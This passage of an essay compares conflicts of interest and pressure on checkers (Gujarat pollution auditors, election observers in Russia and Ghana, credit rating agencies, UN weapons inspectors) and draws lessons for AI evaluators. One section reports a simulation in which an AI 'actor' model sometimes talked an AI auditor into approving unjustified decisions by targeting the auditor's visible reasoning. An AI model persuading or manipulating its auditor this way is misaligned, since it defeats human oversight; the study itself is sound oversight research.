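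These findings are consistent with the Gujarat results if pay and back-checks work mainly against deliberate fabrication and less against sincere misjudgement. An evaluator paid a flat fee from a central fund might still see the developer as its client if it negotiates with the developer's staff every day. Moore and colleagues conclude that removing the partisan relationship may be the only cure. For AI, this would mean at least that the evaluator takes its instructions from someone other than the developer.

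Disclosing conflicts of interest is a cheaper and popular remedy, but it can backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. One explanation is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. Because the advisers had an obvious reason to mislead, the experiment is better evidence about deliberate exaggeration than about unconscious bias. Still, an evaluator who admits to a conflict of interest does not correct for it by doing so, and readers may not know how large a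 correction to make.

### A simulation with AI auditors

AI models already review some of the work of other models, and these reviewers have no careers or friendships to protect. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2026 blog post, describes a simulation that tested whether argument alone can sway them. One model, the "actor", played an organisation that had to justify a purchase, an exception to access rules or the release of an AI model, and another model played its auditor. In all 150 cases the actor had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to satisfy the policy. In one case, an AI model had met its overall performance target but did badly for some small-business customers.

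The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions the actor then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict. The simulation varied whether the actor could reply, how much of the evidence and reasoning each side could see, and whether the auditor was reminded to stay independent. In 12% of cases the auditor began with an objection, received no new evidence and approved the decision anyway, sometimes with caveats. With the reminder, this fell to 4%, and all of these remaining failures were in cases about AI model disclosures, especially where the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and aim its reply at the point the auditor doubted. In the 25 cases where the actor could not reply, the auditor never wrongly approved.

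This is weak evidence. If the true failure rate without a reply were 8%, a run of 25 cases would still show no failures about one time in eight. Every case also deserved a rejection, so an auditor that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The reminder may have made the auditor more likely to reject any argument, without making it better at telling good arguments from bad. Nobody paid or threatened the auditor, so the simulation provides no evidence about bribery or intimidation. Models also may not respond to persuasion as people do.

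The author suggests a useful rule that an auditor who drops an objection should identify the new evidence that answered it or explain why the objection no longer matters. The author worries that a strict version would block legitimate reinterpretation of the same facts. A looser version would take little extra work where human evaluators show developers a draft, as METR did with its four participants. It would leave a record of which findings changed after the developer commented, and why.

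### Observers at polling stations

Experiments with election observers, who do not normally depend on fees from the officials they watch, test whether the presence of a checker changes behaviour. Researchers send observers to randomly selected places and compare the official figures there with those from elsewhere.

Susan Hyde ran the first such experiment with international observers, during Indonesia's 2004 presidential election. Most outsiders regarded the election as democratic, yet the observers' presence measurably affected the incumbent's vote. Officials may follow procedures more carefully when a foreigner is watching, so this effect does not prove fraud. *Improving electoral integrity with information and communications technology* counts Hyde's work among the studies that found benefits in particular settings, but notes that cross-country comparisons tend to find that international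 observers have no effect or a harmful one. It suggests that the usual practices of observer missions may explain the difference, since missions often don't choose locations at random.

Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues found that election observers had a large effect on reported results in Moscow during Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, in a study summarised in FREE Policy Briefs' *Accountability in Russia* (2012). The researchers selected every 25th polling station from lists of the city's 3,164 ordinary stations, and a civic group, Citizen Observer, had enough volunteers to cover 156 of the 185 selected. Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013) reports that the organisers kept the destinations secret from officials and observers until the last possible moment. The ruling party, United Russia, officially won about 46.5% of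 the city's vote. Its share was 10.8 percentage points lower at stations with observers, and turnout was 6.5 points lower. The lower turnout is consistent with observers preventing ballot stuffing, because every stuffed ballot counts as a voter. The researchers estimated that fraud gave the party at least 635,000 votes in Moscow.

The Moscow result is a poor guide to what observers achieve in general. In *Election observer effects*, Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016) randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities for the same election and found only small effects on turnout and the ruling party's vote. An evaluation of the Russian observer group Golos, published by AidData, also found little evidence that its observers prevented ballot stuffing, although the evaluation may use the same data. Moscow may have had more fraud to prevent, or officials in other cities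 may have cared less about being watched.

### Displacement

A party that wants to cheat can move its cheating to places where nobody is watching. This displacement can make a checker look more effective than it is. Ichino and Schündeln (2012), in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, designed an experiment to detect it in Ghana in 2008. The Electoral Commission had expected to register 800,000 new voters that year but registered nearly 2 million. The presidential run-off was decided by fewer than 50,000 votes, so false registrations could have changed the result.

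The researchers worked with a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups in 39 constituencies containing 868 electoral areas. They picked 13 constituencies at random and sent observers to about a quarter of the areas in each. Since 2004 the number of registered voters had grown by an average of 26% per area. Growth was about 3.5 percentage points lower in observed areas than in unobserved areas of the same constituencies. But each observed area within five kilometres raised an area's growth by about 2.7 points. Party agents were bringing supporters to registration centres in vans and buses, so they could drive past an observer to the next centre. The estimates also suggest that growth was about 4 points lower throughout the constituencies with observers. This wider reduction is less certain, and if it did not occur, displacement could have cancelled most or all of the reduction in observed areas.

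Hanson's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana* summarises early results from a larger test during Ghana's 2012 election. The researchers placed 1,000 observers at 30% of polling stations in some constituencies, 50% in others and 80% in the rest. If parties move their fraud to unobserved stations, it should be worst at the few unobserved stations in heavily covered constituencies. The researchers counted stations that had more ballots than voters, or more voters than names on the register. Observed stations were about 60% less likely to show such fraud. Where coverage was high, excess voting at unobserved stations rose by only 13%, so observers reduced fraud overall.

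The average combined very different results. In the strongholds of the two main parties, a lot of fraud moved to unobserved stations. In competitive constituencies, fraud fell even at stations without observers. The final article, *Electoral Fraud or Violence* (Asunka, Brierley and colleagues, 2017), also examined violence. Observers reduced it at the stations they watched, but in competitive areas party activists moved it to stations without observers. Asunka and colleagues argue that moving fraud takes a strong local network, which a party has in its strongholds, while moving violence takes much less organisation.

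Cheating can also move to another time or another stage of the process. In Russia's presidential election of March 2012, observers in St Petersburg collected signed copies of the count from 269 polling stations. According to FREE Policy Briefs, Vladimir Putin had about 50% of the vote in these copies but 65% in the official result. Someone had evidently changed the figures at the commissions that added up the polling stations' counts. *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2024) describes a three-day municipal election in Vlasikha, near Moscow, where Makarov was a member of the local election commission. Candidates and observers watched almost continuously by day, but the law kept them out at night. Photographs and videos showed signs of tampering with the ballot bags in seven of nine precincts, which suggests that someone replaced the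 ballots overnight. Neither case is an experiment, and the cheats might have used these methods even without observers, but both show that a checker can do its job well and still miss the fraud.

AI developers have similar opportunities to move problems out of view when evaluators see only the models due for release. Random, unannounced checks help only if they can reach everywhere the problem could move. Measuring displacement also requires data from places the checkers did not visit, which the researchers in Ghana collected.

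### When the other side can retaliate

Most of these experiments took place where the checker was fairly safe. In Gujarat the regulator helped design the reform and could close a plant that failed to file an audit. Polluters had lost a court case to scrap the audit requirement, but they had challenged the scheme rather than any auditor's findings. Ghana's observers had official accreditation. No experiment tested what happens when a checker faces a lawsuit or arrest over its findings.

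Moscow is a partial exception, because officials could remove the observers and often did. At 38 of the 156 stations, the volunteers never obtained an official copy of the count, either because officials had dismissed them or because the head of the commission illegally refused to provide one. The 10.8-point effect includes these stations. Maria Petrova, one of the researchers, told Princeton University that the vote differed somewhat even where observers could not stay to the end, and suggested that their arrival had frightened some of the people involved. Observers can evidently deter some fraud even if they are later expelled. But these volunteers worked for a single day and, unlike most AI evaluators, did not need the officials' goodwill afterwards.

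Observers deter only people who worry about witnesses. *Nabliudenie kak institutsionalnyi faktor*, a study of elections in St Petersburg in 2021, cites Fredrik Sjoberg's comparison of three former Soviet republics. Polling stations with observers had less fraud and ballot stuffing in Kyrgyzstan and Georgia, but in Azerbaijan violations continued in front of the observers.

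## Credit rating agencies: payment by issuers and pressure from governments

Credit rating agencies publish grades for borrowers, from AAA for the safest down to D for default. Three firms dominate the business: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Their grades matter because laws and contracts refer to them. Many pension funds may hold only "investment-grade" bonds, those graded BBB− or above, and banks and insurers need more capital to hold lower-graded bonds.

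The researchers in Gujarat could follow a change in how auditors were paid for only two years. Issuers have paid credit rating agencies since the early 1970s, and researchers can compare the ratings with what borrowers later did. The agencies also rate governments, which can retaliate in ways no factory owner can.

### How borrowers came to pay

Rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings, which worked only as long as subscribers did not pass the ratings on. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the economist Lawrence White's observation that the industry changed its business model just as cheap photocopying spread. Under the new issuer-pays model, investors could read the ratings for free. In 2008 S&P charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the value of most deals, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate,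 a $500 million bond would bring in $212,500.

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. A stronger economy or safer bonds should have raised both agencies' ratings, so neither explains why S&P caught up.

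S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise cut the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, or about $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that created a larger conflict of interest, either because they were likely to bring higher fees or because their credit was weaker and the issuer needed a good rating more.

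A higher rating can also reflect better information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and finds that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ones. The paper attributes this to the non-public information an agency gets through its contract with the issuer. Both accounts can be true, because a company can show an analyst its confidential forecasts and also press for a better grade. But better information alone does not easily explain why S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict was larger.

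Charging investors creates conflicts too. An investor who owns a bond wants its rating to stay high, and one who has bet against it wants a downgrade. Egan-Jones, an American agency that investors pay, told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it did not know which way its subscribers had bet. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the SEC found that Egan-Jones staff did know in some cases, and sanctioned the agency in January 2013 for misstatements in its application for official recognition.

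Investor-paid ratings are not consistently stricter than issuer-paid ones. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with the three large issuer-paid agencies. S&P's corporate ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate. An agency's methods and reputation evidently matter as well as its source of income.

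### Structured products before the 2008 crash

Ratings of structured products were inflated by far more than a fifth of a category. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into layers, called tranches. Investors in the top tranche have first claim on the money coming in, so they lose nothing until losses have wiped out the tranches below. The rating agency decides how large the AAA tranche can be, and the bank benefits from a larger one because investors accept less interest on AAA debt.

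Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs rated by one of the leading agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's own model allowed to be rated AAA with the share the agency approved. The published article reports frequent upward adjustments, and their 2009 draft gives the sizes. The agency raised the AAA share in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment across all CDOs was 12.1% of the pool. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed the least AAA debt. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model share, the model allowed an average of 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest, the agency made almost no adjustment.

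An agency may have good reasons to override a model, such as a manager's skill or insurance that covers some of the losses, but these factors did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, when they should have held up better if the analysts had seen strengths that the model missed. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs also met only the agency's standard for AA. Allowing for both the adjustments and this lower standard, Griffin and Tang calculate that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of investment grade.

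The draft also describes how banks bargained with the agencies over ratings. Banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. They usually needed a minimum grade from a named agency to sell a CDO. If the agency refused to give that grade, the bank could redesign the deal, or pay a small fee to break the contract and try a competitor.

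None of this proves that analysts lied. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts, and an SEC examination of more than two million emails had found little beyond a few embarrassing ones. But analysts who repeatedly settled doubtful points in the client's favour would leave few incriminating emails. The comparison between model and rating was possible only because the agency had recorded both, which is another reason for AI evaluators to record how their findings change.

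A second rating gave investors less protection than they might have expected. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that an agency was more likely to depart from its own model when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This goes beyond rating shopping, because the stricter agency changed its own opinion to keep the business.

### What competitors do to a rating

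Legislators have often proposed more competition as a remedy for poor ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this idea on corporate bonds, using the growth of Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely by industry. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the following six years, while in transport it barely grew. Becker and Milbourn could therefore check whether ratings by Moody's and S&P changed more in the industries where Fitch grew faster.

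Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the incumbents' ratings were higher by the equivalent of one step for one company in five. Following the same companies over time and controlling for their finances reduced the estimate to about one in nine. Ratings also became less useful for predicting default. In one test, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

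Becker and Milbourn think the main cause was that the agencies cared less about their reputations, because a new competitor reduces the future profits that a good reputation protects. Rating shopping is a less likely cause in this market, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays.

Becker and Milbourn's result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also used Fitch's market share but corrected differently for unobserved variation between industries, and found no relation between competition and ratings. Evidence from abroad is closer to the original finding. HKUST (2023) describes research by Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and colleagues in which global agencies issued more inflated ratings after losing market power. Becker and Milbourn also mention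 a contrary case, in which S&P's entry into insurer ratings, previously issued by a single agency, made ratings more informative. These studies do not establish that competition always harms rating quality, but they give little reason to expect that it reliably improves it.

A competitor paid by investors rather than issuers may have a different effect. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, examined how S&P's ratings of a company changed after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began rating it too. The sample contained 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, according to CFA Institute's 2014 digest. S&P's ratings became about three times more responsive to changes in credit risk. Xia measured that risk separately with a standard model of default, so the evidence does not come only from bond and share prices.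 Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades.

S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones had given the lower rating. This suggests that S&P feared the embarrassment of missing a problem that another agency had already published. If it had simply been copying useful information, it should have responded to higher ratings as well. Li (2025) found in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* that managers also volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, so some of these changes might have happened anyway, although Xia used several methods to isolate Egan-Jones's influence.

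These findings suggest that an independent checker can be valuable even if its work is no better than its competitors'. But Egan-Jones could rate a company without permission because listed companies publish detailed accounts, whereas the issuer of a CDO could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information about the deal. AI developers are more like CDO issuers, so an independently funded evaluator could play the role Egan-Jones did only if it had a right of access or could learn enough from the public model.

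### Analysts and their next employers

Rating analysts often leave for the companies and banks whose debt they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared departing analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, these analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers. They did not inflate the ratings of the other companies they covered, so general leniency does not explain the inflation. Market measures of credit quality also indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

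*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) reached a more favourable conclusion about the job market for analysts. Kempf traced the careers of 245 Moody's analysts who rated 24,406 structured securities between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that underwrote deals Moody's rated. Kempf measured accuracy using later corrections to the ratings by a separate Moody's team, and compared analysts who rated the same type of product at the same time. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to join one of these banks.

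To test whether banks had simply hired analysts who were already good, Kempf looked at periods when banks suddenly wanted more staff, and at analysts whose contemporaries at Moody's had just left for banks. The same analysts became more accurate when their chances of a bank job improved. A one-standard-deviation rise in those chances went with a 38% to 44% improvement in accuracy, which suggests that they worked harder to impress prospective employers.

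The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Kempf also found that optimism about a particular bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, but not at banks in general. ProMarket, reporting on a 2017 draft, adds that accuracy on the future employer's deals began to fall in the analyst's last year at Moody's. The hope of a better job seems to improve most of an analyst's work but distort the small part that concerns the likely employer. That part could still matter greatly if it included the most important deals.

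Kempf therefore prefers barring analysts from joining companies they have recently rated to barring them from joining any bank. The distinction is useful on Wall Street, where an analyst has many possible employers. It would matter less in frontier AI, because an evaluator who had recently tested models from each of the leading developers could not join any of them. A narrower alternative would be to take evaluators off work on a developer as soon as they discuss a job with it, and have someone else review what they recently wrote about it.

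### When the party with the bad grade is a government

In August 2011 S&P lowered the credit rating of the United States from AAA to AA+, the country's first downgrade. The Treasury replied that S&P's calculations contained a $2 trillion error. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for fraud over its ratings of mortgage securities and collateralized debt obligations before the 2008 crash. S&P called the suit retaliation for the downgrade. In a court filing, Harold McGraw, the chairman of its parent company, said that Timothy Geithner, then the Treasury secretary, had telephoned him a few days after the downgrade and warned him of a response from the government. The Treasury denied that Geithner had threatened the company.

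The parties settled in February 2015, before a trial could test the claim. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion, half to the Justice Department and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing. ThinkAdvisor (2015) reports that S&P also acknowledged, in a statement of facts from the Justice Department, that it had so far found no evidence of retaliation. This is weaker evidence than a judge's finding would have been, because a company may agree to such a statement to end an expensive case, whatever it believes.

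Other facts count against the accusation. The investigation began before the downgrade, and the CDO research shows there were real grounds to examine ratings from that period. S&P was the only agency the department had sued, but Moody's, which had kept the United States at AAA, agreed in January 2017 to pay almost $864 million over similar conduct. Even so, the dispute exposes a weakness that a verification body can reduce. If the body has done poor work elsewhere, a government that resents one accurate report can find lawful grounds to investigate or sue it, and outsiders will struggle to tell what the motive was.

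In Italy, individual employees of rating agencies faced prosecution. In the summer of 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, prosecutors in the southern town of Trani seized documents from rating agencies' offices in Milan. S&P cut Italy's rating by two steps in January 2012. The prosecutors later charged several current and former S&P managers and analysts, and one Fitch employee, with market manipulation and sought prison sentences. The court acquitted all of them in March 2017.

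Consumer groups' complaints had prompted the investigation, and Italian prosecutors do not take orders from ministers, so the prosecution was not clearly government revenge. Whatever the motive, the analysts spent years under threat of prison for their published opinions. Dal Bó and colleagues' model of immunity does not include this harm from a failed accusation. Insurance or an employer's legal fund can pay for lawyers but cannot shorten the wait for a verdict.

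The World Bank's *Doing Business* report had a different weakness, because the countries it ranked were also the Bank's owners. Each year it scored about 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2020 the Bank suspended the report over irregularities in the data, and it later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's findings, published in September 2021, concerned events in 2017, when the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. A draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. WilmerHale concluded that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed the team to improve the result. Staff changed some of the inputs, and the published edition ranked China 78th again. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data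 in the 2020 edition, and some employees said they had feared retaliation if they objected.

Georgieva, who by 2021 headed the International Monetary Fund (IMF), rejected the findings about her. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the report in 2017, said that she had never pressured him to change the data and that WilmerHale had used only part of his account. The economist Joseph Stiglitz called the inquiry a hatchet job. The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in office. Her responsibility remains contested, but the irregularities are better established, because the Bank had already found them in its own review and corrected China's rank to 85th.

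The Bank ended *Doing Business* on the day it released the inquiry. A panel of outside academics had also advised it to stop selling governments advice on how to improve their scores, an arrangement with much the same conflict of interest as issuer-pays. According to WilmerHale, superiors who wanted China's support passed the pressure down to the people compiling the data, so China did not need to threaten those people itself. A government centre that tests AI could be vulnerable in the same way if its parent ministry were also seeking investment from the developers.

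### Reforms in the United States and Europe

Congress rewrote the rules for rating agencies in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The act requires agencies to report on their internal controls and to disclose their methods, the accuracy of their past ratings, and when analysts leave for companies they have rated. The act also created an office at the SEC to supervise the agencies, and it allows the SEC to suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings prove inaccurate. Another provision required federal bodies to remove references to ratings from their rules, so that a high rating would be worth less to issuers.

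The Senate had voted for a more radical change, an amendment by Senator Al Franken that passed by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010. It would have stopped issuers from shopping for a structured product's first rating by creating a board, with investors in the majority, to choose the agency that gave it. Issuers would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others. House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a study. They told the SEC to set up a system for assigning agencies afterwards if it judged one appropriate, unless it found a better alternative.

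The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never created the board. Critics had argued that investors would mistake an assignment for official approval, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. They also doubted that a board could measure an agency's performance quickly enough, since a bad rating may take years to become apparent. This last objection is serious, because nobody can check a ten-year bond rating within days, as an engineering college in Gujarat could do by repeating a pollution reading. Many AI evaluations are closer to the pollution readings, because a second team with the same model and tools can rerun a test.

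A milder SEC measure gives competing agencies access to the information that an issuer of structured products provides to the agency it has hired, so that they can publish unsolicited ratings. Few have done so, presumably because nobody pays for the work, which suggests that a right of access needs to come with funding.

The European Union adopted rules on rotation, ownership and liability for rating agencies in 2013. The European Commission had proposed that most issuers change agencies regularly, but the final law requires this only for re-securitisations, which are structured products built from other structured products. An agency may rate new re-securitisations from the same source for up to four years and must then stop for as long as its contract lasted, up to a maximum of four years. Small agencies are exempt. A shareholder with at least 5% of one agency generally may not own 5% or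 more of another, and an agency may not rate a company if one shareholder owns at least 10% of both. Investors and issuers can claim damages if an agency breaks certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence and the breach affects a rating.

European rules require agencies to publish a calendar for their ratings of governments in advance, which makes it harder for a government to press for a delay or for an agency to time a downgrade for effect. Agencies must also give the party they rate a full working day before publication to point out factual errors, which is long enough to correct a figure but leaves little time for a lobbying campaign.

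### Keeping regulators away from the content

A government that regulates rating agencies could use that power to obtain better ratings for itself, so US and EU law both include a non-interference clause. A 2006 US law bars the SEC and the states from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods used to produce them. The EU regulation bars EU supervisors and member states' public authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or with methodologies. Regulators can still check whether an agency managed its conflicts of interest and followed its own published method.

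These clauses give an agency a clear legal answer to a supervisor who objects to a downgrade, but much less protection against officials who describe their complaint in other terms. The European clause was already law when the prosecutors in Trani brought charges of market manipulation, and the American one leaves the government free to sue over fraud. An exception for fraud is necessary, because an agency that knowingly sells false ratings should not be able to use its independence as a defence. The clauses also protect poor methods, not just unpopular findings. A version for AI evaluators could reduce this problem by letting a panel of independent experts publicly criticise methods but not change results.

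### Whether liability made ratings better

Before Dodd-Frank, American agencies usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions, which the Constitution protects as free speech. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) explains that plaintiffs had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under the act, they need only prove that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation.

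A second provision made agencies liable as experts if an issuer included their ratings in its official registration documents. Issuers needed the agencies' consent to do so, and the agencies refused. The market for asset-backed securities froze almost at once, and the SEC suspended the requirement for structured products. The agencies could force this change because issuers needed their ratings to sell securities. An AI law that imposed heavy liability on evaluators and required an evaluation before release would risk a similar standstill.

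Dimitrov and colleagues studied the act's effect on ordinary ratings by comparing corporate bonds before and after July 2010, using data from 2006 to 2012. They found no sign that ratings became more accurate. With other factors held constant, the odds of a rating below investment grade rose by a factor of 1.19. The odds of a false warning, meaning such a rating on a bond that did not default within a year, rose by a factor of 1.84. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the fall in the company's share price from 2.46% to 1.25%.

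Their explanation is that an agency can expect a lawsuit if it gives a good grade to a company that collapses, but is unlikely to be sued over a bad grade for a company that survives. The agency therefore protects itself by grading low, and investors learn to discount its warnings. Consistent with this, Dimitrov and colleagues found stronger effects in industries where Fitch had a small share and Moody's and S&P had more future profits to protect. In the quarter of industries with the least competition from Fitch, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold.

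The measure of false warnings is crude because most risky companies survive any given year, and more survive when the economy is recovering. Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic conditions, but a later study casts doubt on the wider conclusion. In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam examined 1,180 rating events from 2003 to 2014, treating the financial crisis as a separate period. Downgrades moved the prices of simple bonds, such as those of companies with few lines of business, more after Dodd-Frank than before the crisis. The effect of downgrades on the prices of complex bonds did not change significantly.

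Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that prices reacted most strongly to downgrades during the crisis, and the earlier study's "before" period included those years, which would make later reactions look weak. If the newer result is right, the threat of liability, together with the removal of ratings from official rules, improved the agencies' work mainly where checking was cheap. Evaluating a frontier model is expensive, so the same threat may achieve little there. The safest lesson for AI is to attach liability to misconduct in the evaluation, such as skipping a promised test or concealing a result, and to apply it equally to reports that are too harsh and too lenient.

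Official findings since the reforms show that commercial pressure on analysts has continued. In November 2022 the SEC announced that S&P would pay $20 million to settle charges that it had broken the rules on conflicts of interest. According to the SEC, sales staff had tried in 2017 to influence analysts who were rating a mortgage security for a client. S&P had reported its own breach to the SEC. The charges concerned the pressure on the analysts, so the SEC did not have to decide whether the rating was correct. The non-interference clause would have made that difficult.

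## Nuclear and weapons inspectors in Iraq and Iran

Weapons inspectors have to enter the country they check, so its government can hold them at a gate, refuse them visas or detain them. Credit rating analysts are less exposed, because those based abroad can keep publishing even if a government that resents a rating sues their agency.

Two organisations inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body in the United Nations system, dealt with nuclear weapons. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles until the Security Council replaced it with another inspectorate, UNMOVIC, in December 1999. The IAEA also carries out the inspections in Iran.

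### Iraq's obstruction

Iraq accepted inspections in April 1991 under the terms that ended the war. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes a mandate to go anywhere at any time, which future inspectorates are unlikely to receive. Under a plan the Security Council approved in October 1991, Iraq also had to accept every inspector UNSCOM chose.

In September 1991 an IAEA team led by the American David Kay found many documents on Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear weapon. According to a United Nations chronology, Iraqi officials confiscated some of them. The inspectors refused to give up a second set, and the Iraqis refused to let them leave with it, so the team spent four days in a car park. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership* reports that the inspectors slept on top of the documents to protect them. Rolf Ekeus, the head of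 UNSCOM, said the documents included personnel files that identified the programme's key scientists. Iraq let the team leave with the documents after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement action.

Nearly 30 of the 44 team members were American. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, said they wanted the documents "for CIA purposes", a charge American officials dismissed as nonsense (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

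Later, Iraq more often obstructed inspections by delaying them. In July 1992 it kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks, and what they found inside suggested that someone had removed material in the meantime. In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside another site filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping ash into a river.

That autumn Iraq also turned inspectors away from sites it called presidential, of which it eventually listed eight. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, flew to Baghdad in February 1998 and negotiated an early form of managed access, in which diplomats accompanied the inspectors under special procedures. The agreement preserved the inspectors' right to enter, but they completed their first visits only on 4 April, about six months after the first refusals. By then Iraq had had plenty of time to remove anything portable.

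Cooperation soon broke down again. Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* records that Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. Iraq briefly relented in November under threat of attack. In December Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspectors, and the United States and Britain prepared to bomb the country. The media-criticism group FAIR points out that Butler withdrew his staff for their safety and that Iraq did not expel them. But Iraq refused to let inspectors return for almost four years.

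### American intelligence inside UNSCOM

UNSCOM depended heavily on a few governments, which lent it nearly all its inspectors and kept paying them, an arrangement called secondment. They also supplied its satellite pictures, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) observed that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip. UNSCOM could hardly have started within weeks without this help, but the help also gave those governments an opportunity to use the inspections for their own purposes.

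*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) describes an operation that UNSCOM knew about. In 1996 and 1997, its inspectors carried commercial radio equipment to intercept coded messages among Saddam Hussein's closest security forces, who also guarded hidden weapons. The inspectors hand-delivered the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said in a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum that the United States took control of the system in April 1998. American officials acknowledged that they gave Butler and his American deputy the parts of the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. They argued that UN resolutions had asked governments for intelligence, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same units to guard its weapons and its leader. Sources in Annan's office told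 reporters that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for the December bombing.

A second operation was a clearer abuse, if the reports are right. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a March 1999 Washington Post article based on unnamed American officials. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras to its Baghdad office. They allegedly hid antennas in the equipment that picked up conversations between Iraqi commanders, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing about it. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether UNSCOM had known.

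The revelations gave Iraq a reasonable objection to inspections and weakened UNSCOM's support in the Security Council. They do not prove that Kay's team was spying in 1991, and Iraq had been hiding weapons programmes long before the eavesdropping. The revelations also matter for proposals to monitor AI developers with equipment in their data centres. A developer would want to examine such equipment before installation, and the verification body would need to check that the developer had not tampered with it.

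### What UNMOVIC changed, and what it lost

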